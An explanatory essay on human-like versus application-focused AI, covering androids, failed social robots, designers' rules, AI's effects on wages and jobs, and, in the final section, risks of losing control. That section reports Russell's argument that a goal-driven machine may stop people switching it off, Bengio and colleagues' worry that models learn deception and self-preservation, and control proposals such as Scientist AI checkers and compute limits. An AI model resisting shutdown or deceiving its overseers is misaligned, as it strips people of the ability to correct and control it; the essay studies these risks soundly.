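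Hiroshi Ishiguro, also at Osaka, builds androids, which are robots made to look as much like real people as possible. One is a remotely controlled copy of himself. He wants to know what makes people feel that another person is present. In one experiment, volunteers saw an android for about two seconds. Most noticed that it was a machine when it kept still, but most didn't when it made the small, restless movements that people make without thinking. A human actor couldn't replace the android in this kind of experiment, because an actor can't completely suppress those movements.

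Ishiguro's result gives some support to Shneiderman's warning against using the methods of such science in products. If a few small movements can make people take a machine for a person, a manufacturer can create that impression long before the machine has the abilities to justify it.

### What happened to social robots on the market

Breazeal also founded a company, Jibo, in 2012 to sell what it called the first social robot for the home. According to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, the robot recognized faces, leaned in when it answered a question and purred when someone stroked its head. It reached its first backers in September 2017, after long delays. The Robot Report wrote that the company had spent nearly $73 million by the time it laid off most of its staff, and the company closed in 2018. Mayfield Robotics stopped making its home robot Kuri the same year, and Anki, the maker of the toy robot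 Cozmo, failed in 2019. Human-Robot Interaction Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) named only one probable exception, Sony's robot dog Aibo, which doesn't look human.

These failures are weak evidence against social cues themselves. Jibo's main competitors were smart speakers such as Amazon's, which have human voices and often human names. Buyers seem to have accepted these cues but declined to pay extra for a body that moved charmingly and did little more. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* compares the three robots to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that sold poorly before Palm succeeded with a similar idea. Since then, companion chatbots have gained hundreds of millions of users. So there was a market for artificial company, although so far most of it has gone to products without a body.

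The robots did make people fond of them, but unlike ordinary toys, they can stop working when their maker goes out of business. When Jibo's owners learned that this would happen to their robots, one owner's eight-year-old granddaughter wrote to the robot, "I will always love you. Thank you for being my friend." Families who had bought Moxie, a $799 robot for children, got similar news in December 2024. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that Moxie's maker had run out of money, could offer no refunds and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days.

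### Rules for designers

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that nobody should build robots that people could owe anything to. Her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) has a deliberately provocative title, and in it she explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she added that she had assumed everyone agreed humans cannot be slaves, and had meant the earlier title to assert that robots aren't human.

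Bryson argues that somebody will always own robots, because people design, manufacture and sell them and determine their goals. Since owning a being with a person's moral claims would be wrong, she concludes that builders have a duty not to create one, or to let customers think they have. She wants builders to back up a robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human instead of a robot from a burning building. She would also avoid a human shape where possible and give owners access to the program behind the social interface. However, a backup is of little use to a child whose robot depended on a company that has closed.

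Bryson worries about responsibility as well as affection, because the company or army that deployed a machine can escape blame if people think the machine made the decision. She also thinks time spent socializing with machines is mostly taken from time with other people, though she accepts that it may help some isolated people. Kirk and colleagues found no average benefit over four weeks, but that doesn't rule out a benefit for the loneliest.

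She also helped write the five principles drafted in 2010 at a meeting held by two British research councils and later formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The principles are addressed to the people who design, sell and use robots, because robots can't be responsible for anything. The fourth says that designers should not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and should make it clear that robots are machines. The commentary gives the example of a manufacturer that waits until an owner is attached to a robot pet, then claims that the pet has needs that cost money. It permits a robot to give an impression of intelligence, provided that users can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the robot is.

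The group found this principle, which requires transparency and bans exploitation, the hardest to word. Transparency alone doesn't seem to protect people very well. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that they were talking to a chatbot, and three quarters still rated it conscious. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined a healthcare robot whose information contradicted people's memories. Many participants who suspected a malfunction were still likely to follow the robot's recommendations, whether it explained a lot about itself or very little. The ban on exploitation is more promising because it restricts the seller rather than relying on the user to see through the illusion.

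Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025) that within two or three years developers could build AI that convincingly appears conscious, using existing techniques and others that would mature in that time. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he worries that many people will believe they are, become absorbed in the illusion and campaign for AI rights, at the expense of people and animals. He wants companies to stop their systems from claiming feelings such as shame or jealousy, or a wish to live independently. He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement.

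Suleyman acknowledges a difficulty with this plan. Fluent language, long memory, the ability to set goals and the freedom to act on them are all on his list of ingredients for seemingly conscious AI, but they also make an assistant useful. A developer can easily stop an assistant from claiming to have feelings, but removing its memory would make it a worse product. Suleyman himself is trying to build the most "supportive AI companion imaginable", and such a companion with a good memory will seem conscious to many users even if it never claims to be.

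Researchers who study the welfare of AI systems object that some systems may soon have a non-negligible chance of being conscious and so deserve moral consideration. Suleyman calls this premature and dangerous. If those researchers are right, his rule could prevent a system from reporting real suffering. But a language model learns from human writing how to talk about suffering, so it could produce such reports whether or not it felt anything. Allowing them would upset users without showing whether the suffering was real.

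Rules about appearance also don't cover the many machines that have no human features but that people still treat as having minds. Bryson recalls well-educated colleagues telling her that it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot that didn't work. That robot had a human shape, but people also talk to their plants and doorknobs, and some owners of the Tamagotchi, a simple electronic pet, became so absorbed in it that they caused fatal car accidents. Bryson replies that people who talk to plants have friends and relatives who know that plants don't understand. That safeguard is weaker for someone who talks to a chatbot alone. Bryson isn't trying to stop anyone from naming or petting a robot, as long as most people know what it is.

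Even the coldest design doesn't entirely prevent attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users' sadness at parting increased over the month across all versions. But a chatbot's manner does affect attachment, and its maker can make it less friendly without any measured loss of helpfulness. An emergency guide robot has no friendliness to reduce, so its maker would do better to program it to lower its arms and stop giving directions once it is lost.

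## Whether machines replace workers or help them

Most workers have no say in the machines their employers buy. An employer can use a machine for *automation*, where it takes over a task a person did, or for *augmentation*, where it makes a person more productive or able to do new tasks. Some economists fear that researchers who try to match human abilities are steering employers towards automation, and that this leaves most people worse off. Others reply that nobody can predict a machine's effect on workers from what its designer intended.

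### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the best-known version of the fear that machines will replace workers. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson uses "human-like" AI to mean machines that can do what people already do, whether or not they think like people.

Suppose a company employs a translator. While no machine can do her job, the company has to pay her well and take her opinions seriously. Once a machine can do it, she can't demand much more than the machine costs. The income she loses goes to the company and to whoever owns the machine.

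Brynjolfsson traces this loss of bargaining power to who owns knowledge. Nobody can buy a person's know-how separately from the person, and no one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business. Companies therefore have to share money and decisions with many people. But a company can own, copy and concentrate the knowledge in a computer.

Wealth also buys political influence. A government could tax the owners of the machines and give everyone a share, but people whose work nobody needs would have little leverage if the owners later changed their minds. They would be in the trap because they would have lost the power to get out. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the bargain as they became more powerful.

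Augmentation has the opposite effect on bargaining power, because a machine that needs a skilled user makes the user worth more. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Brynjolfsson says median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and credits this mainly to augmentation. He thinks automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, automated all the work of his time, including weaving tunics, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and of the goods they already knew, but nothing like modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

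The Greek example assumes that the machines never invent anything. AI models now produce original mathematics, so automation might create new goods too. If so, it could add a great deal of value after all, but people would have even less bargaining power, because inventing is one of the things employers still need them for.

Brynjolfsson thinks three groups favour automation for reasons of their own:

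- Professors like to set students the problem of copying a human ability, because they already know that it is possible and useful.
- Managers find it easier to swap a machine for a worker and measure the saving than to redesign a whole business.
- Policymakers tax labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

He doesn't want to slow technology down. He would remove the tax advantage, or even reverse it, and have governments pay for more training. Companies underinvest in training because a newly trained worker can leave for a competitor.

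One of his reassurances is less convincing now. In 2018 he and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, but today's language models can do many more of those tasks. A worker's position can also weaken long before a machine can do her whole job, because an employer who needs half as many hours of that work can employ half as many people to do it.

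### Tasks, wages and new work

Economists use the task model to work out when automation lowers wages, and Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, review recent versions of it. In its simplest form, the economy's output requires a fixed range of tasks, and spending is spread evenly across them. Machines do a share *I* of the tasks and people do the rest. Labour's share of income is then 1 − *I*, and

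*average wage = (1 − I) × output per worker*

Suppose machines do 40% of the tasks, so workers receive 60% of income. If machines take over another 10% of the tasks, *I* rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and workers receive 50%. The average wage then rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%, because 0.6/0.5 is 1.2. Automation always lowers labour's share in this model, but it can raise wages if the machines are productive enough.

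Many machines raise productivity only a little. Suppose the machines that take over the extra tenth of tasks do them for 5% less than people did. Total costs then fall by only about 0.5%, far too little to make up for workers' smaller share. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed this form of the model, call such cases "so-so automation". A supermarket's self-checkout, for example, replaces a cashier mostly by having customers scan their own shopping. In practice, falling wages partly limit so-so automation, because workers become cheaper and the next machine is no longer worth buying.

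The creation of new tasks is the main force in the other direction. Suppose people and machines each do 50 of 100 equally important tasks. If 25 new tasks appear that only people can do, people do 75 out of 125, and labour's share is back to 60%. Data science is a recent example. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000.

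In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think new tasks are the main reason automation has not driven labour's share of income towards zero. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. They also point out that rich countries, which have automated the most, pay a larger share of income to labour than poor ones, with 60.5% in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa in 2020.

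New tasks may not arrive in time or go to the people who need them. British handloom weavers lost about two thirds of their earnings in the early nineteenth century, and wages generally recovered only later, as railways, new industries and offices needed staff. In the United States, the new kinds of work that appeared between 1940 and 1980 were in much the same occupations as existing work. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work went to professionals, technicians and managers, whose jobs often require a degree.

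The simple model also assumes that people keep spending the same amount on each task when some become cheaper. In the studies of software output, AI's work was worth little without more human work to go with it. If that is also true outside software, spending will shift towards the tasks that people still do, and labour's share will fall by less than the formula predicts.

### What industrial robots did to wages

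The best-known measurement of automation's effect on workers concerns industrial robots, which do jobs such as welding, painting and packaging. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measures each place's exposure to robots by combining each industry's general progress in robotics with the local mix of industries. If car makers everywhere are adopting robots, for instance, a town with many car workers is more exposed than a town with many hospital workers. The paper uses this measure rather than comparing places by their number of robots because a factory might buy robots when local business is good or when workers are hard to find.

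They applied this method to 19 industries and 722 *commuting zones*, areas where people both live and work. Between 1990 and 2007, US companies added about one robot per thousand workers. Brown reports in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* that this increase reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77% in an average zone, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its area.

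The effects on the whole country were smaller, because robots in one town can make goods cheaper for people in another. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, or $168 a year for a worker earning $40,000. By their estimate, each robot eliminates 3.3 jobs, for a total of about 400,000 by the time of the study.

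These results are fairly convincing. Before 1990, the places later most exposed to robots followed similar trends to other places, and the effects remain when the researchers leave out the car industry, which used 38% of the robots. The national estimates are less certain than the local ones, because comparing towns can't reveal benefits that reach every town equally. The results may not apply where employers can't fill vacancies, as in Japanese nursing homes.

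Workers without a degree lost the most, but even people with master's degrees didn't gain. Earlier office computers, by contrast, helped many educated workers. A separate study of French manufacturers, co-written by Acemoglu, found that firms that bought robots became more productive and profitable, while total employment in their industries fell. So a factory owner may be right that robots saved her company, even if they eliminated more jobs at competing firms than they saved at hers.

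The robots in the study were specialized and could not converse or walk. Their makers had put applications first, solving a problem that factories would pay to have solved. Machines can therefore replace workers while resembling people only in the results they produce, and putting applications first does not by itself protect jobs.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Those who want AI to assist people usually assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. They compared these results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread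 of the scores.

The combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would outscore about 74% of people working without AI. But the combinations did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study show the difference:

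| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong. The people who judged the birds knew when to overrule the AI, but those who judged the reviews often overruled it when it was right.

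Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They used 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, which barely overlapped with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 measurements, because few experimenters test the AI by itself. It also isn't clearly worse than the 2024 figure, since the margins of error overlap. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

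These findings are a serious problem for anyone who wants people and machines to work as partners permanently. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and on those tasks, letting a person make the final decision will tend to make the work worse. Licklider expected the partnership he proposed to end for much the same reason.

But the experiments don't cover every kind of partnership. The 2024 analysis included only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone, so it left out work that neither could do without the other, where a partnership should be most valuable. In most of the experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and one of them then chose which answer to use. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance. In the newer analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't,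 whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so researchers still have to test whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

An employer may also keep a person in charge for reasons that test scores don't measure. The law may require a doctor to approve a prescription, or customers may want somebody they can hold responsible.

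### Young programmers and the fall in labour's share

The clearest sign that AI is already affecting jobs is falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that employment among US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers had grown. Customer service and other jobs highly exposed to AI showed a similar pattern. In surveys, executives said they planned larger cuts than they had recently made.

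This is what one would expect if AI now does the simple work that companies used to give beginners. The age pattern also makes a general collapse in demand for software a less likely explanation, because that should have hurt older developers too. But companies that become cautious for any reason often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze mainly affects people looking for their first job. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. If AI is the cause, companies that save money by hiring fewer beginners now may be short of experienced developers in the 2030s.

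Some people also cite the fall in labour's share of US income in 2026 as evidence that AI is replacing workers. In the simple task model, automation lowers that share.

Labour's share of income was shrinking long before chatbots came into use, so the fall alone is not enough to show that AI caused it. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share fell from 58% of US national income in 1981 to 52% in 2016, and from 74% to 46% within manufacturing. They associate much of that fall with older kinds of automation, and other economists also blame foreign trade and the growing power of large companies.

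Labour's share of income can also fall without any worker becoming worse off. If pay stays at $50 while all other income rises from $50 to $52, labour's share drops from 50% to 49%. Large profits for companies that sell AI chips could have this effect even if no employer had replaced a worker with a machine. To attribute the fall to automation by AI, economists would need to show that the share fell most in the industries that use AI most. Acemoglu and Restrepo made this kind of comparison for robots.

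### Proposals for AI that helps workers

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by letting people do more. It is a demanding definition. They sort technologies into five types, and only one of them clearly qualifies:

| What the technology does | Example | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Hardly changes | Depends |
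| Improves a machine already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Hardly changes | Depends |
| Takes over workers' tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | No |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Yes |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Fingertip blood-oxygen meter | Could rise or fall | Depends |

To show that the same AI could have quite different effects, they imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The first tells an untrained person what to do at each step. Airlines would save money because they would no longer need to pay for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults and learn faster, although experienced mechanics might face more competition from beginners. The third retrains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for this work is growing and almost nobody does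 it yet, so the tool helps mechanics without taking work from anyone.

They argue that AI is better suited to assisting people than to replacing them, because a machine working alone has to be almost flawless. A stethoscope can be imperfect because the doctor using it can allow for its limits. This argument works well for surgery but less well for work where mistakes are easy to fix or where people make just as many. Acemoglu and colleagues also wrote in February 2026 that AI wasn't ready to automate most expert work. The proofs and physics calculations that models produced later that year make this claim harder to defend for fields with checkable answers.

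Several of the examples that Acemoglu and colleagues give already exist. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, has a tool that reads sensor data from factories and drafts maintenance advice, which an engineer then corrects. It has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Almost 80% of US patent examiners have used AI search tools that find earlier inventions similar to the one they are judging. Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively call the patent tools pro-worker, because the tools might just save labour. They also have no data on how the Schneider tool has affected wages.

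A simpler case from China has better evidence. Food couriers there often have to phone customers to get into a building, which puts couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery company gave its app a chatbot that turns the courier's typed words into speech and the customer's speech into text. Couriers with hearing impairments had been getting worse reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and they went on to outperform their hearing colleagues, probably because they tended to work longer hours and stay in the job longer.

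If such tools help both workers and firms, companies ought to be buying them already. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the market supplies too few, though they admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. One reason they give is that managers may want workers who are easy to replace. Workers whose special knowledge a company depends on can demand a share of its profits, so the company may automate their jobs even if total output falls, as long as its owners earn more. They also blame AI developers, whose businesses are built on selling automation, and a belief within computer science that AGI is the field's highest goal.

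Their nine proposals rely largely on powers that governments already have. Public programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of school spending. Governments could use this buying power to get AI that supports nurses and teachers, but they would first need to hire people who understand the technology. Research grants could go towards designing AI that works well with people, and prize competitions like DARPA's could keep the developers competing.

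Other proposals would change the rules for companies. Congress could stop taxing the hiring and training of workers more heavily than equipment and software. Antitrust authorities could make it easier for firms whose business doesn't depend on automation to compete. Workers could have a formal say in how employers use AI, and some control over AI trained on their own work. Licensing rules could let nurses with good tools do some of the work that only doctors may do now.

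Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, writes in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he was "very much annoyed" by these ideas. He finds a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability will tend to make that ability less valuable. Universal education likewise ended the advantage of the few who could read and write, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. He also thinks the effects of technologies are too hard to predict for governments to pick good ones, and that economists should instead look for something specific that the market fails to price, as they did with pollution.

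The comparison with schools is a good one, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't say that spreading expertise is bad. They say that some workers gain and others lose, as they did when literacy spread. Gans is also too harsh in saying that none of the proposals has an obvious connection to a bias in the market. Taxing labour and software equally would correct a bias visible in the tax code. His criticism fits the proposals to buy or fund particular kinds of AI much better, because officials would have to guess how employers will use them.

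Acemoglu and colleagues praise a tool that is meant to make cleaners more independent by giving them instructions and then checking the finished work by camera. They contrast it with the app that Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. But they suspect that there is little technical difference between the two, and they can't say whether employers will come to use the first in the same way as the second.

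### When automation helps other workers

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply to Brynjolfsson. They argue that workers have different skills, so a machine that replaces one person's skill can give that skill to many others. Someone who lacked only that rare skill for a job can now do it.

Their model shows when this happens. In the model, a job consists of two tasks that depend on each other, such as diagnosing patients and caring for them. Only specialists can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. To illustrate, suppose there are 100 specialists and 200 other workers. Each specialist does both tasks and produces $100 a day, all of which she receives in wages. The other workers can't get into the profession, so they earn $40 a day elsewhere.

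Now an AI can do the first task. Each worker spends the whole day on the second, which would double output to $200, but coordinating with the AI wastes 40% of that, leaving $120. The AI costs $30 per worker, so $90 remains. If employers compete for staff, all 300 workers can earn $90. The specialists lose $10 a day each, while the others more than double their pay. Total wages in the profession rise from $10,000 to $27,000 a day.

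If the 100 specialists were the only workers, the same AI would leave everyone with $90 instead of $100. Nobody would gain overall by adopting it, but employers could still threaten to, and the threat alone might push the specialists' pay down. This is close to Brynjolfsson's trap. Whether automation is good for workers as a group therefore depends partly on how many people were kept out of the work because they lacked the skill.

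London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Free digital maps then gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. Existing taxi drivers' wages fell, but many more people began driving. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive there for Uber alone. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call this change pro-worker. They calculate that taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the average American income from work in 2000 and 55% in 2018, though part of that fall may reflect new drivers who work only a few hours a week. The two groups of economists mostly agree on what happened, but they weigh the newcomers' gains against the established drivers' losses differently.

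In a software-support call centre, an AI system suggested what workers should say to customers. Novices and the least productive workers improved a great deal, while the best gained little or nothing. Agrawal and colleagues would call this automation, because the system did something that skilled people already did, but it narrowed the productivity gap between workers. The chatbot for Chinese couriers fits their argument equally well, because it automates phone calls that other couriers make themselves.

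They add that augmentation can increase inequality. Personal computers grew partly out of Engelbart's plan to help people solve hard problems, and together with the internet they let people do things nobody could do before. But educated workers who were already well paid benefited most, while many clerks and bookkeepers lost their jobs. Even Brynjolfsson's bulldozer, which augments its driver, replaces a crew of workers who dug with shovels.

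These examples show convincingly that a designer's intention does not settle the outcome, but they do not show that the outcome will usually be good. Agrawal and colleagues chose cases that suited their argument, and say it is an open question whether such cases will prevail. They also concede that the companies that own the AI may have enough market power to keep most of the gains. In the example, a monopolist that raised the price of its AI from $30 to $75 per worker would leave $45 for wages. The specialists would then lose more than half their pay, and the others would gain $5.

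Their argument also depends on people still being able to do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Specialist machines leave many such tasks, but a machine that met OpenAI's definition of AGI, by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, would leave far fewer. A nurse with a good diagnostic program could do some of a doctor's work and might earn more. If a robot could also change dressings and calm frightened patients, the hospital would have less reason to employ the nurse.

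## How the choice of aim changes the risks

How safe a machine is depends less on its purpose than on its capability, generality, autonomy and resemblance to people. Researchers who try to match the full range of human abilities tend to increase several of these at once, while those who start from one application can often leave some out. For example, a hospital that replaced its nurses with a general machine would have to trust it with drugs, records and patients.

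### What each property adds

The more capable a system is, the more serious any mistake or misuse becomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol, gives drug discovery as the standard example, because advances that help chemists find medicines can also help someone make a weapon. A program that only designed molecules would carry this risk too.

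A general system can be misused in more ways than a specialized one. AlphaFold is of little use for fraud, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people trying to use its general-purpose Claude models for hacking, political influence, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A general system is also harder to confine, because it may get round a barrier with a skill nobody expected it to need.

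Autonomy removes people's chances to notice that something is wrong, and it also removes the need for accomplices. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, points out that anyone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to persuade a team of chemists to commit an obvious crime. The chemists can refuse or call the police. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

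Making machines human-like does harm mainly by affecting what people believe about them. People may trust a machine more than they should, and criminals can use one to impersonate a victim's daughter or bank manager.

| Property | Harm it makes more likely | Can a single-purpose machine cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Greater damage from a mistake or misuse | Yes |
| Generality | Misuse in many fields; ways round limits that nobody foresaw | Rarely |
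| Autonomy | Damage that grows before anyone steps in | Yes |
| Human-likeness | Misplaced trust, attachment, impersonation | Yes |
| Capability, generality and autonomy together | Loss of human control | Probably not |

### Why losing control does not depend on resemblance

People lose control of a system when they can no longer correct or stop it. In a 1951 lecture that Russell recalls in *If We Succeed* (2022), Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 2008 AAAI set up a panel whose tasks included responding to fears of losing control.

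Films usually show a humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, dismissed that plot in a 2019 New York Times essay quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). What worries him is a machine that can use more information and look further ahead than people can while pursuing an objective that people gave it. The argument has four steps:

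1. People give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, or the machine learns a slightly different objective that produced the same behaviour in training.
2. A capable machine finds ways of achieving the objective that nobody intended.
3. Nearly any objective is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and has more resources. In Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.
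4. The machine therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it feels nothing about them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger requires intelligence, goals and *affordances* (the range of actions open to a system). They claim that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. None of the three requires a face, a body or a human way of thinking. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be brilliant but unable to change anything. A chess program has a goal and plays superbly, but it has no information about the people who could unplug it. Aguirre's version of the list is autonomy, generality and intelligence.

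The third step is the most doubtful. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI at Oxford, points out that a system with a limited task and a deadline has little use for survival or extra resources, however intelligent it is. A translation program could draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry and history and use it only to translate the next sentence. The argument therefore applies best to machines with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

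Resemblance to people may also add to the risks. Bengio and colleagues think a model trained on human writing may learn deception and self-preservation from it. They also worry that someone will give a machine a drive to survive just to make it better company. They don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they argue for caution because of how bad it would be.

### Three ways to avoid the combination

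In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes building many limited systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services, instead of one general agent. Together they could do anything a general machine could, because one of the services would be developing new services. Suppose a city wants to redesign its bus network. One system asks officials what they need, a second proposes routes, and a third, developed separately, looks for faults in the proposals. The officials choose a plan and the job ends. Engineers improve the systems in a separate process, so the versions the city uses don't rewrite themselves, and the engineers can test them before release.

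Drexler thinks building AI services instead of agents gives up almost nothing except a machine that modifies itself and pursues broad goals of its own, which he thinks would add little value. But he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and a set of connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Good services would also make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and he expects someone to do so unless others actively prevent it.

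The industry has since moved towards foundation models, so a single model can now supply most of the services in the bus example. Drexler allowed for services with very broad knowledge, so this shift doesn't refute him. But he relied on independent systems to check each other, and a proposer and a checker built on the same model may share blind spots.

Bengio and colleagues would instead keep an AI's broad knowledge and remove its goals. In their proposed *Scientist AI*, a world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to simpler ones. In the usual scheme, each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting weight, so if two theories fit equally well, one that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight.

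To estimate whether an action would do harm, the system averages over all the plausible theories:

*P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)*

Suppose an ordinary AI agent in a hospital proposes a dose of a drug. One theory of the patient's illness is 90% likely and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm. Another is 10% likely and implies a 50% chance of such harm. The average risk, weighted by likelihood, is about 5.1%, so a Scientist AI that blocks anything above 1% would block the dose. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report a 0.1% risk and allow the dose.

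The Scientist AI can also answer as if it didn't exist, so an election forecast, for instance, wouldn't account for its own effect on voters. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer, because it would bring its answers closer to the one correct set of probabilities. But researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than leading models.

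A Scientist AI is designed not to act, so a person or another machine would have to carry out any experiment it suggested. If that machine is an ordinary agent and the Scientist AI only checks its decisions, the risks of an agent return and safety depends on the check. Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent. They also admit that a user could turn the Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, doing that, and reporting the result back.

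Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to forbid AI systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Governments would track the computing power developers use and set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run a model. Developers of such systems would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. More limited systems would face lighter rules. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the computing limits because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips.

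He would still allow much of what he calls tool AI, including a general and intelligent system that only answers questions, or an autonomous one that only drives a car. He doesn't think all tools are safe, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. If a tool acts on its own, he wants its makers to estimate how likely it is to fail and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other fields where failures can kill people.

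Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two thirds every year. If that continued for five years, a developer who stayed under today's limit could train a model that would require 243 (3⁵) times that limit with today's methods. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to amounts of computing that universities and ordinary companies own.

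### Russell's redefinition of the goal

Russell doesn't want to give up machines that are fully general and act on their own. He thinks the field was wrong to define a machine as intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve *its* objectives. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he says the field should have aimed for machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. This sounds like the application aim, but it still allows general, autonomous machines.

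*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out Russell's three principles. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues explained why this uncertainty could make a robot willing to let people switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is considering rebooking its owner's holiday. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value the change at +10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the robot proposes the change and she stops it whenever she would dislike the result, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by letting her decide. If it were certain that she wanted the change, it would gain nothing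 from asking.

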